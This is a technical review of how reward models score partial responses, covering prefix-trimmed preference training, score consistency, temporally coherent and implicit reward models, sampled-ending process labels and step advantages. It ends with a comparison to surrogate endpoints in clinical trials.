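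Xiao and colleagues also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on models trained with DPO and with a related method, SimPO. The average score rose in six of the eight combinations of model and method, stayed the same in one and fell in one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, two of the four DPO models got worse (Llama-3-Base fell from 53.6% to 51.1%), while all four SimPO models improved. They warn that trimming may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the verdict depends on the final answer.

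The largest gain came in the safety task. After training on trimmed pairs that favored the safer response, the Mistral model replied safely to 82.1% of 500 harmful instructions, compared with 45.2% after training without trimming. A response that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so in this task the label for the whole response mostly fits its beginning too.

Part of the improvement elsewhere may have little to do with beginnings. SamPO, a competing method, counts only a random subset of a response's tokens to reduce the influence of length. It raised the Mistral model's length-controlled rate under DPO from 12.9% to 22.4%, most of the way to POET's 24.7%. But it brought no gain with SimPO, while POET raised the rate from 20.0% to 24.2%, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

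The consistency rates also don't predict which models improve. In one comparison using SimPO, a setting with 93.8% consistency lost 2.8 points, while settings with 98.5% and 98.9% gained 2.0 and 2.9. But the Mistral model improved by 4.2 points with SimPO and 11.8 with DPO in a setting with only 91.4% consistency, so a 6% error rate is not always too high. The setting that lost points also had much smaller differences in quality between preferred and rejected responses, which may have mattered more than the errors that trimming introduced.

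### Score consistency and very short fragments

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, study much shorter beginnings. Their interest is in search methods that build a response piece by piece and use a reward model to choose each piece. They propose that a reward model for this purpose should have *score consistency*. For any two responses $y^1$ and $y^2$ to the same prompt $x$, and at every length $t$,

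$$r(x, y^1) \ge r(x, y^2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x, y^1_{<t}) \ge r(x, y^2_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. In words, whichever response has the higher score at the end must never have been behind.

Score consistency is a very strict requirement. In the earlier example, two prefixes of equal length, A and B, lead to success 70% and 40% of the time. Suppose successes score higher than failures. Some responses that begin with A succeed while some that begin with B fail, so A must score at least as high as B. The reverse also happens, so B must score at least as high as A, and the two scores must be equal. A reward model that correctly gave A 0.7 and B 0.4 would therefore violate score consistency. Two prefixes can have different scores only if every response that begins with one is at least as good as every response that begins with the other.

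Xie and colleagues prove that a score-consistent reward model can guide a search to the response the model scores highest. Their proof shows that no competing prefix scores higher than the beginning of that response, but competitors may tie with it. For example, a model that gives zero to all unfinished text is perfectly score-consistent but gives a search no guidance. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption about ties to guarantee that the search finds the highest-scoring response.

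The researchers used a simpler measure, the share of preference pairs in which a reward model gives the preferred response's prefix the strictly higher score. Their data came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies in conversations. Ordinary reward models, trained on complete responses, agreed with the label in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the models they trained on inherited labels reached only about 65% at 50 tokens.

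Even a perfect forecaster would pick the eventual winner in only 78% of labeled pairs of A and B, and reward models' scores conflict with some labels even when the models are given the full responses. The 60% figure therefore does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports on reward models that choose between recordings of interactions, each a series of images with the accompanying actions and reasoning. These models agreed with the reference preferences 64.37% of the time when given only the first image and 69.29% when given all 26. Agreement with only the first image was therefore within 5 percentage points of agreement with the whole recording, which was itself well below 100%.

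Xie and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, judge the fragments directly in place of humans. The models' choices matched the inherited labels in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. Ties may explain why the rate at 5 tokens is below the 50% expected from guessing, because the formula counts a tie as a disagreement and many replies start with the same few words. If 20% of pairs tie and the judge's choice matches the label in 55% of the rest, the agreement is 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%.

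The ordinary reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. At 5 tokens, both agreed with the labels much less often than they agreed with each other. This makes sense if both were responding to the words they were shown, while the label depended on words that came later.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The 98.5% and the 45% measure different things. Xiao and colleagues kept all of the shorter response and often most of the longer one, whereas Xie and colleagues kept at most 50 tokens of each. Xiao and colleagues also had a model finish the text before ArmoRM scored it, while Xie and colleagues' judges saw only the fragments. The evaluation prompt for HH-RLHF states that the answers may be incomplete and asks for the better of the two, not for a prediction of which will be better when finished.

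The labels also came from different sources. In the 98.5% setting, one reward model made both judgments, while for HH-RLHF, people labeled the responses and language models judged the fragments. The higher figures are somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to trim the ends of long responses, but the lower ones are more relevant to a method that scores text after every token.

### Keeping a fixed share of each response

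Qi and colleagues tested beginnings indirectly. They cut both responses in each pair to the same percentage of their own lengths, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of complete responses. When they trained on the Skywork dataset, accuracy was 75.85% with whole responses, 76.35% with the first 40% of each response, and 69.92% with the first 25%.

The total stayed steady, but accuracy in individual categories changed a lot, in opposite directions. When the model was trained on the first 40% of each response instead of the whole, its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. With another dataset, RLHFlow, discarding half of every response raised reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%. The model trained on whole responses had probably learned a misleading pattern from the later text, since removing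 text that was merely irrelevant would have made little difference. Qi and colleagues likewise suggest that cutting responses removes noise from the data.

Performance dropped when more than half of each response was cut. On four criteria in UltraFeedback, including helpfulness and truthfulness, average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 88.25% with the first half and 70.5% with the first tenth. DPO showed a similar pattern. Training on whole Skywork responses raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 21.45% to 24.90%, and training on the first halves raised it to 25.19%. Training on only the first quarters left it at 21.13%, slightly below its starting rate.

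Quality also shows early in answers written by people, so the effect isn't peculiar to machine-written text. In a test with SHP, a dataset of such answers, accuracy on RewardBench was 70.1% with whole answers, 70.6% with half and 67.1% with a quarter.

However, cutting by percentage reveals to the learner which response was longer, because half of a 400-token response is still twice as long as half of a 200-token response. Someone monitoring a response as it is written also could not make this cut, because they would not know its final length. When Xiao and colleagues trained their Mistral model with DPO, keeping half of each response gave a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%. Trimming both responses to the same length before halving them gave 24.9%.

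Qi and colleagues do not take their results as a reason to use short training data. They warn that it may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value, because such training mainly shapes the opening of a response.

### Comparing a reward model with itself

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a reward model's score for an unfinished response predicts its score for the finished one. The test used 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of up to 128 tokens, scored every 32 tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after 32 tokens and 0.97 after 96.

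Kendall's τ, which depends only on order, is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It rose from 0.42 after the first block (32 tokens) to 0.84 after the third (96 tokens). If there were no ties, the two scores ordered 71% of pairs alike after the first block and 92% after the third.

These figures are higher than the 57% and 60% that Xie and colleagues found on the same dataset, partly because they come from an easier test. The same reward model produced both scores, so any lasting bias, such as favoring polite phrases, raises the correlation. By the third block, the model had also read at least three-quarters of the text it would eventually score. A high correlation means that the early score is useful for predicting the model's final score, but it doesn't show that the final score matches a person's preference.

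A second experiment, by Quamar and colleagues, used a different judge, GPT-4.1. They built responses block by block, generating several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest score. GPT-4.1 then compared these responses with ordinary ones for harmlessness. With the same total budget, Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of comparisons when most of the candidates went to the early blocks and 73% when the schedule gradually shifted candidates toward the later ones. For a version of the model already trained with DPO, though, a schedule favoring the later blocks did best. So the opening often has a large influence on the final verdict, but how large depends on the model.

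### What a judge of a fragment is judging

Asking people to compare fragments directly seems to avoid the problem of inherited labels, but it is unclear what a preference between two fragments means. Researchers have proposed three formulas for this preference. Each gives a fragment a score, and the chance of preferring one fragment to another depends on the difference between their scores. Let $G$ be the reward earned within the fragment.

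- **Partial return** is $G$ itself. The judge counts what has been achieved so far and ignores the future.
- **Regret** is $V^*(\text{start}) - [G + V^*(\text{end})]$, where $V^*$ is the expected future reward if the best possible policy takes over. It measures how much the fragment has lost compared with ideal play, and the judge prefers less of it. This version applies when actions have predictable results.
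- **Bootstrapped return** is $G + V(\text{end})$, where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come.

Suppose a coding agent earns a point for each of ten tests that its program passes. In run A, the agent has applied quick fixes and the program passes four tests so far, but its design can never pass more than six. In run B, the agent has rewritten the core of the program, which passes only one test so far, although an ideal programmer could continue from there and pass all ten. If this agent continued both runs, it would finish A with six tests passing and B with an average of five.

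| | Run A | Run B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 4 | 1 | A |
| Regret | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting this agent to continue | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting an ideal programmer | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 9 = 10 | B |

Three careful judges could therefore disagree about these runs without any of them making a mistake. They would agree about finished runs, because nothing would be left to forecast. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that regret and partial return give the same preferences when two segments start in the same place and both run to the end, again assuming predictable results. Bootstrapped return gives the same preferences too if the judge expects no reward after the end. Preferences between complete responses to one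 prompt therefore can't show which formula people would apply to fragments.

Knox and colleagues argue for regret over partial return. In one of their examples, a traveler on a grid loses a point for every step until reaching a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both score −2, so their partial returns are equal. But the steps away have a regret of 4, because the traveler has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, while the steps toward the goal have a regret of 0. Most people would prefer the steps toward the goal. In the group's earlier experiments, regret also fitted people's choices better than partial return did.

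*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that regret relies on the judge knowing how the world works. In its version of the grid, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so the person prefers a path to the left. A learner that interprets this choice as regret, and knows that the left side is a dead end, will conclude that the person values being there. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to a high estimate of $V$ and still infer that the goal is the treasure.

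A simulation tested this with two artificial judges who shared a goal but held different beliefs about a five-by-five grid. The learner could recover the shared goal from either judge's choices, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths to reach reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same place, because the estimates of the future then cancel out. This speedup isn't available for text, because the state of an unfinished response is everything written so far, and two different prefixes therefore never end in the same state.

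When a task has only a final verdict, an unfinished response has received no reward, so $G$ is zero. A judge then has no reason to prefer one fragment to another based on partial return. Bootstrapped return reduces to the judge's forecast, which equals the value of the prefix if it is correct for the model that will continue. In that case, direct judgments and training on inherited labels have the same target ranking, because inherited labels also reflect how each beginning tends to end.

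The theory behind POET uses another forecast, the future value under the best policy. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each beginning's score includes this value, comparing beginnings of equal length leads to the same ideal policy as comparing complete responses. They can't compute the value, so they substitute the final labels, which depend on endings that actual models wrote. In the coding example, run B is better when we compare the best possible continuations, but run A has the higher average over the agent's own endings.

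## Training reward models to score unfinished text

A reward model gives useful scores to prefixes only if developers train it with targets for them. Most datasets contain one verdict for each response or pair of responses, so developers have to derive the earlier targets. They can copy the verdict to each prefix, blend it with the model's own predictions for later prefixes, or sample new endings for each prefix and count how many succeed.

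### Copied labels and softened labels

The simplest method trains a model to predict the final label from every prefix. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sorting medical abstracts by topic. After reading four tokens, a classifier trained only at the last token was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common topic. Training on every prefix raised four-token accuracy to 30.5% and full-text accuracy from 80.6% to 81.1%.

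A copied label is a noisy target for an early prefix because so much can still happen. Maystre and colleagues therefore replace part of it with later predictions. Their method, TC-λ, relies on the martingale property, that a correct forecast equals the average of the next forecasts. For a response with $T$ tokens and label $y$, the target after token $t$ is

$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, y + (1-\lambda)\left(p_{t+1} + \lambda\, p_{t+2} + \cdots + \lambda^{T-t-1} p_T\right),$$

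where each $p$ is the prediction that a previous version of the model makes at that later point. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the copied label. With $\lambda = 0$, it is just the next prediction. If three tokens remain, the predictions are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the label is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.71.

The later predictions help because they contain information from other responses. Suppose 200 runs start in one of ten states, pass through ten shared states at random, and then succeed half the time. About 20 runs begin in each starting state, so a success rate estimated from those 20 has a standard error of 0.11. A better estimate combines where the starting state leads with the success rate from there, measured across all 200 runs. Maystre and colleagues prove that with enough data this divides the squared error by ten, reducing the standard error to about 0.035. Two different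 text prefixes never lead to exactly the same state, so a language model gets this benefit only to the extent that it treats similar prefixes alike.

On four text datasets, TC-λ improved accuracy after four tokens by 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points over copied labels. On full texts, the differences were under one point, and one was negative. On grade-school math, a small verifier trained this way ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time after eight tokens.

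However, the math verifier was trained on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so its output is not the chance of success. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a prefix with a 90% chance of success is average for that problem, and the verifier learns from the balanced data to score it 0.5. A prefix with a 50% chance of success gets 0.1. A developer who halted every solution scored below 0.2 would therefore discard some that had a 50% chance of success.

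### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Preference data contain only a winner, not an outcome for each response. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) works around this by training the model's internal states. The loss makes the states at two points in a preferred solution more similar, and the states of preferred and rejected solutions less similar. A prefix's score is the similarity between its state and the average final state of preferred solutions. On partial solutions to math problems, the trained model's rewards separated correct from incorrect attempts better as more of the text was included, while an ordinary reward model's performance was erratic. One weakness is that when two solutions share an opening, the loss cannot make their states there less similar, because those states are identical.

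Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), the method that Nikulkov proposes, works on the scores themselves. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and uses the model's own final score as the target for earlier ones. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, each response adds two penalties:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - [r_K])^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - [r_k])^2.$$

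The lookahead penalty compares every score with the final one, which is the Monte Carlo method of learning values in reinforcement learning. The smoothness penalty compares each score with the next, as temporal-difference learning does. In the main experiments, the lookahead penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness penalty has a weight of 0.1.

The square brackets mark a *stop-gradient*, so training treats the number inside as fixed and adjusts only the other score. Without it, the smoothness penalty would also pull each score toward the one before it. The best score would then be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, and would no longer be a forecast.

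The stop-gradient in the lookahead penalty is meant to keep poor early guesses from distorting the final score. Nikulkov reports that final accuracy falls faster without it, but the paper's tables, as captioned, show the opposite. At a penalty weight of 1.0, accuracy on whole responses was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. At the weight used in the main experiments, the two versions differed by 0.1 percentage points.

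The next table shows how often each model picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from the Skywork dataset, first from half of each response and then from the whole. The ordinary models were trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Base model | Ordinary, half (%) | TC-λ, half (%) | TCRM, half (%) | Ordinary, whole (%) | TCRM, whole (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
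| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | – | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

TCRM improved accuracy on half responses at every size but barely changed it on whole ones. The lookahead penalty seems to matter more than smoothness. In separate tests on the Llama model, the lookahead penalty alone raised half-response accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9%, while smoothness alone raised it to 61.1%.

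The highest figures also depend on the dataset. TCRM models trained and tested on HH-RLHF were 66.1% accurate on half responses and 72.5% accurate on whole ones. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 76.1% and 81.9%. Because each response was cut at its own midpoint, the halves still reveal the relative lengths of the full responses, which probably inflates the half-response figures.

### What a TCRM score forecasts

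Nikulkov plots the scores for the Fibonacci answer with a 10 where the 8 should be. The ordinary model's scores jump around with no clear pattern. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the correct numbers 13, 21 and 34 appear. The score also falls when an otherwise correct answer continues to an eleventh number.

The recovery makes sense if the score is a forecast of how much a judge will like the answer, since someone might well prefer a list with one wrong number to one that continues 15, 25, 40. It wouldn't make sense if the score were the chance of a fully correct list, because later numbers can't fix the 10.

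A prefix can have a lower expected score than another and still win most comparisons with it, as the earlier example of prefixes C and D showed. A developer therefore can't use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert TCRM scores into win rates, even if every score is a perfect forecast.

Nikulkov also tested whether the scores match the expected final score. Early in a response, they were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. This alone doesn't show a flaw, because even a perfect forecaster would tend to underestimate responses chosen because they turned out well. The errors shrank as responses grew but didn't reach zero, partly because the token that ends a response often changes the score sharply.

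In the third test, however, the remaining change in a score was positively correlated with the score so far, when the two should be unrelated. High scores for prefixes tended to rise further and low scores tended to fall further, so the forecasts were not extreme enough. Nikulkov concludes that the scores are only approximately conditional expectations.

### Rewards from a language model's probabilities

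All the models so far use an extra output layer to produce a score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls such a reward model explicit and contrasts it with an *implicit* one, which can have the same training data, loss and underlying language model but computes the reward from probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more probable.

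The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so this reward is a sum with one contribution per token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the total to predict whether the final answer is correct, then use the partial sums to score prefixes. The definition of $r$ implies that $\pi_\theta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Adding this up over all the ways to finish a prefix gives the prefix's score,

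$$q(\text{prefix}) = \beta \log E_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid \text{prefix}\right].$$

This is an exponential average over the reference model's endings, so high rewards dominate it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments, the score can come close to the reward of the best ending. If 1% of endings earn 0.5 and the rest earn −0.5, the ordinary average is −0.49 but the prefix scores 0.27. Yuan and colleagues consider a score between the average and the maximum useful because a weak model may rarely finish a good prefix correctly. But such a score is far too optimistic as a prediction of how this model will probably do.

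The formula also holds for any two language models, even before training, so it isn't evidence that the scores track correctness. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that implicit rewards still leave prefix scores arbitrary, because training constrains only the total. Accurate rewards for every possible ending would determine the prefix scores, but training covers only a few endings.

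In practice, the partial sums are informative. Implicit models in Nikulkov's comparison chose correctly from half responses 73.6% to 79.8% of the time, and beat TCRM at the smallest model sizes. They were weaker than TCRM on whole responses, where the 32B implicit model chose correctly 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for TCRM.

Gao and colleagues keep the ratio of probabilities but train the prefix scores directly. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) averages the contributions of the first $t$ tokens to get a score $v_t$, then applies the final label to every prefix:

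$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log \text{sigmoid}(v_t - m) & \text{if the response succeeds,} \\ -\log \text{sigmoid}(-v_t - m) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Without the margin $m$ and with an unfiltered sample of responses, the best $v_t$ would be the logit of the prefix's value. The margin pushes successes and failures further apart, so with $m = 1$, a prefix that succeeds 70% of the time would get a score corresponding to 81%. The training data are also balanced, with one correct and one incorrect response per problem. For both reasons, Gao and colleagues describe the result as a score for telling prefixes apart, not a calibrated probability.

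Averaging over the length also makes the score slow to change. After 500 tokens with an average contribution of 1, a single token would have to contribute −1,001 to bring the average down to −1. If one late mistake ruins a solution, the score can fall only gradually over the tokens that follow. This may be why Gao and colleagues look for errors using the contributions within each step instead of the running average.

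Emphasizing late prefixes during training made the smallest model better at choosing among finished answers, and emphasizing early ones made it better at finding mistakes.

### Labels from sampled endings

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. They considered a *soft* label, which is the share of endings that reach the correct answer, and a *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one ending does and 0 otherwise.

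Eight endings give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error of the soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18.$$

In 29% of cases, either two or fewer endings succeed or six or more do, so the label is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. The change from one step to the next is even noisier because both estimates have errors. Its standard error is 0.25, which would hide most changes of 0.1. Halving these errors takes four times as many endings, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that the method already takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on final labels alone.

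A hard label instead estimates the chance that at least one of $N$ endings succeeds. For a prefix with a value of 0.1, that chance is 34% with four endings and 57% with eight, so sampling more endings makes a bad step more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues found this when they checked 160 steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time with four endings, and less often with more. The soft labels moved closer to the human judgments as the number of endings grew. Wang and colleagues still trained their main model on hard labels, which suited their software better, and found that the choice made little difference to its performance.

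Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model to predict a prefix's value along with how far to trust the prediction. The model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the possible values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

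With $\mu = 0.7$, a concentration of 9 gives a standard deviation of 0.14, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05. The loss is the negative log-probability of the number of successes in 16 sampled endings. If only 5 of the 16 succeed, the loss is much larger for the confident prediction (concentration 99) than for the cautious one (concentration 9).

Li and colleagues criticize the usual loss for treating the observed share of successes as the true value. But that loss is equivalent to the log-probability of the count when the value is fixed, so with enough data it already leads to the right mean. The new information is the confidence $\kappa$, which can be low where prefixes that look alike to the model have very different values. A further penalty on $\kappa$ grows with the gap between $\mu$ and the observed share. Since chance alone produces some gap, this penalty lowers $\kappa$ even when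 $\mu$ is right.

Using these uncertainty estimates to choose the best of 16 answers improved accuracy by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 points with four base models. The ability to detect wrong steps barely changed. To test whether $\kappa$ adds anything, Li and colleagues compared their method with one that computed uncertainty from a standard model's mean alone. With one base model, their method solved 25.99% of the problems in a visual math benchmark, compared with 22.37% for the mean-only method, and used about a fifth fewer tokens.

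### Linking individual steps to the outcome

Finding a wrong step is a harder test for models trained on final labels. ProcessBench measures this with math solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A TCRM model trained on math averaged 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best implicit model in the same comparison. A version trained on general preferences scored 23.7. A 72B model trained on step labels scored 78.3 and its 7B counterpart 73.5, so size doesn't explain the gap. But two other step-labeled models scored below 30, which suggests that the quality of the step labels matters a lot.

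In this test, IPVRM improved on ordinary implicit rewards, raising the average from 25.4 to 39.1 with a 0.6B Qwen model but only from 42.2 to 45.6 with an 8B one.

Even a perfect value model could fail at this task. A correct step may lower the chance of success by leading to a difficult calculation, and a wrong step may hardly change that chance if the model writing the response usually corrects the mistake.

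Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train on the location of the first error as well as the final label. For each step $t$, their model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong there, given that it hasn't already. The probability that it is still on track after step $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2)) \cdots (1-h(t)).$$

If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, $S(3)$ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Training raises the final $S$ for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones, where it also raises the probability that the first error occurs at the marked step. The reward for each step is $\log(1-h(t))$, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the final $S$.

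The final label alone can't show which step was wrong, since any one large $h$ is enough to make the product small. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by leaving out the first-error loss. When their model chose among 128 answers to each problem in a math benchmark, accuracy was 56.6% with the full set of error locations, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. With none, accuracy fell as the number of answers grew, from 47.0% with eight to 38.2% with 128. The method therefore still depends on step labels, which in the main experiments came from Wang and colleagues' sampled endings.

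Before the last step, $S(t)$ covers only the errors made so far, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer. In a five-step solution where each step has a 10% risk of a fatal error, a flawless first step leaves $S$ at 1 if the model gives it an $h$ of 0. The prefix's value is only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, because four risky steps remain. $S$ also can't rise, so if a step looks doubtful and gets an $h$ of 0.4, $S$ stays at or below 0.6 even when the next line proves the step was right.

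## Predicting the final verdict and deserving credit for it

A prefix can predict the verdict well without having helped to bring it about. If a model almost always solves a certain kind of problem, nearly everything it writes along the way is likely to be followed by success, including a sentence that only repeats the question. A prediction is enough for deciding whether to halt a response, but deciding which beginnings to reward also requires knowing what each one contributed, because training makes a model write more of whatever is rewarded.

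### Value and advantage

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time. It begins by restating the question, and its chance of success is still 90%. The prefix has a high value, 0.9, but the step changed nothing. The *advantage* of a step measures the change:

$$A^\pi(\text{step}) = V^\pi(\text{prefix with the step}) - V^\pi(\text{prefix}).$$

Here the advantage is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The value before the step averages over all the steps the model might have taken, so a positive advantage means the step was better than the model's average choice at that point.

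Inherited labels can give a step the right credit on average, but only if the learner subtracts the value before the step. If a response has a 0.9 chance of success both before and after it restates the question, the restatement gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the response succeeds and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 when it fails, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Without the subtraction, the restatement would get an average of 0.9 despite not changing the chance of success, and it would get more on easier questions.

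The advantages of the steps in a complete response add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. For a failed answer to the easy question, they therefore total −0.9. If one slip near the end caused the failure, the step containing it receives almost all of the blame, whereas under an inherited label, every step is blamed equally.

In an agent's run, a change in value can also come from luck. Suppose an agent sensibly queries a database that happens to be down, and the agent's chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The query may still have been the best action available. Comparing the value before the action with the value after the observation would penalize the agent for the outage. The query's advantage avoids this because it averages over everything the database might have returned.

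The difference also matters in search, where a program extends several partial solutions, scores the extensions and keeps the best few. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe two candidate steps with advantages of −0.05 and +0.20. If the partial solutions had values of 0.70 and 0.40, the steps would bring them to 0.65 and 0.60. A search that sorts by value would rank the first higher, even though its last step lowered its value. That is still the better choice when only one attempt is left. But Setlur and colleagues argue that a search with a limited budget should also explore steps that make progress, so they rank candidates by value plus a multiple of the advantage. With a multiple of 1, the scores become 0.60 and 0.80, and the second candidate ranks higher.

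The advantages come from a second model, the *prover*. In reinforcement learning, a model's own advantages would add no new information, because training on final outcomes already credits each step with its advantage on average. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can solve the problem from any step, so it gives a useless restatement and a real insight the same advantage, close to zero. A very weak prover fails from every step, so its advantages are also close to zero.

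One kind of prover makes $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. It succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With four attempts, a step that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the prover's chance from 0.19 to 0.59, an increase of 0.40 instead of 0.15. A step that raises $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the prover's chance by less than 0.002. The credit for a step can therefore depend heavily on which prover continues from it. In the experiments, searching with a scorer trained on prover advantages was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions.

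### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to distinguish predicting an outcome from contributing to it. A *surrogate endpoint* is an early or convenient measurement that stands in for a trial's real outcome, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989) set a strict standard for these in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome, so a correlation between the two is not enough.

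Researchers usually turn this standard into four conditions, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate, treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate}).$$

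Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. The treatment's whole effect then shows up in the surrogate.

Prentice uses breast cancer screening to illustrate the difficulty. Researchers would like to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must meet two requirements, and a definition that meets one may fail the other. It must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out cause almost no deaths, and narrow enough that, after such a diagnosis, a woman's risk of dying doesn't depend on whether she attended screening.

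A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be one when comparing cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of a higher risk of sudden death, and the trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared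 with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs and 95% of those on placebo were alive a year after enrolling. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but raised mortality through some other mechanism, which the investigators could not identify.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate leads to a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several formal criteria that statisticians had proposed. Prentice's standard doesn't rule it out either, because it concerns whether a treatment has any effect, not whether the effect is good.

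*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together prevent the paradox:

- Patients with a higher surrogate have better outcomes, in both the treated and the untreated group.
- For every threshold, treatment makes it at least as likely that the surrogate exceeds it.
- At every level of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

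The heart drugs violated the last condition. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a milder failure, in which a drug's toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit it provides through the surrogate. Better surrogate results might then not improve survival at all.

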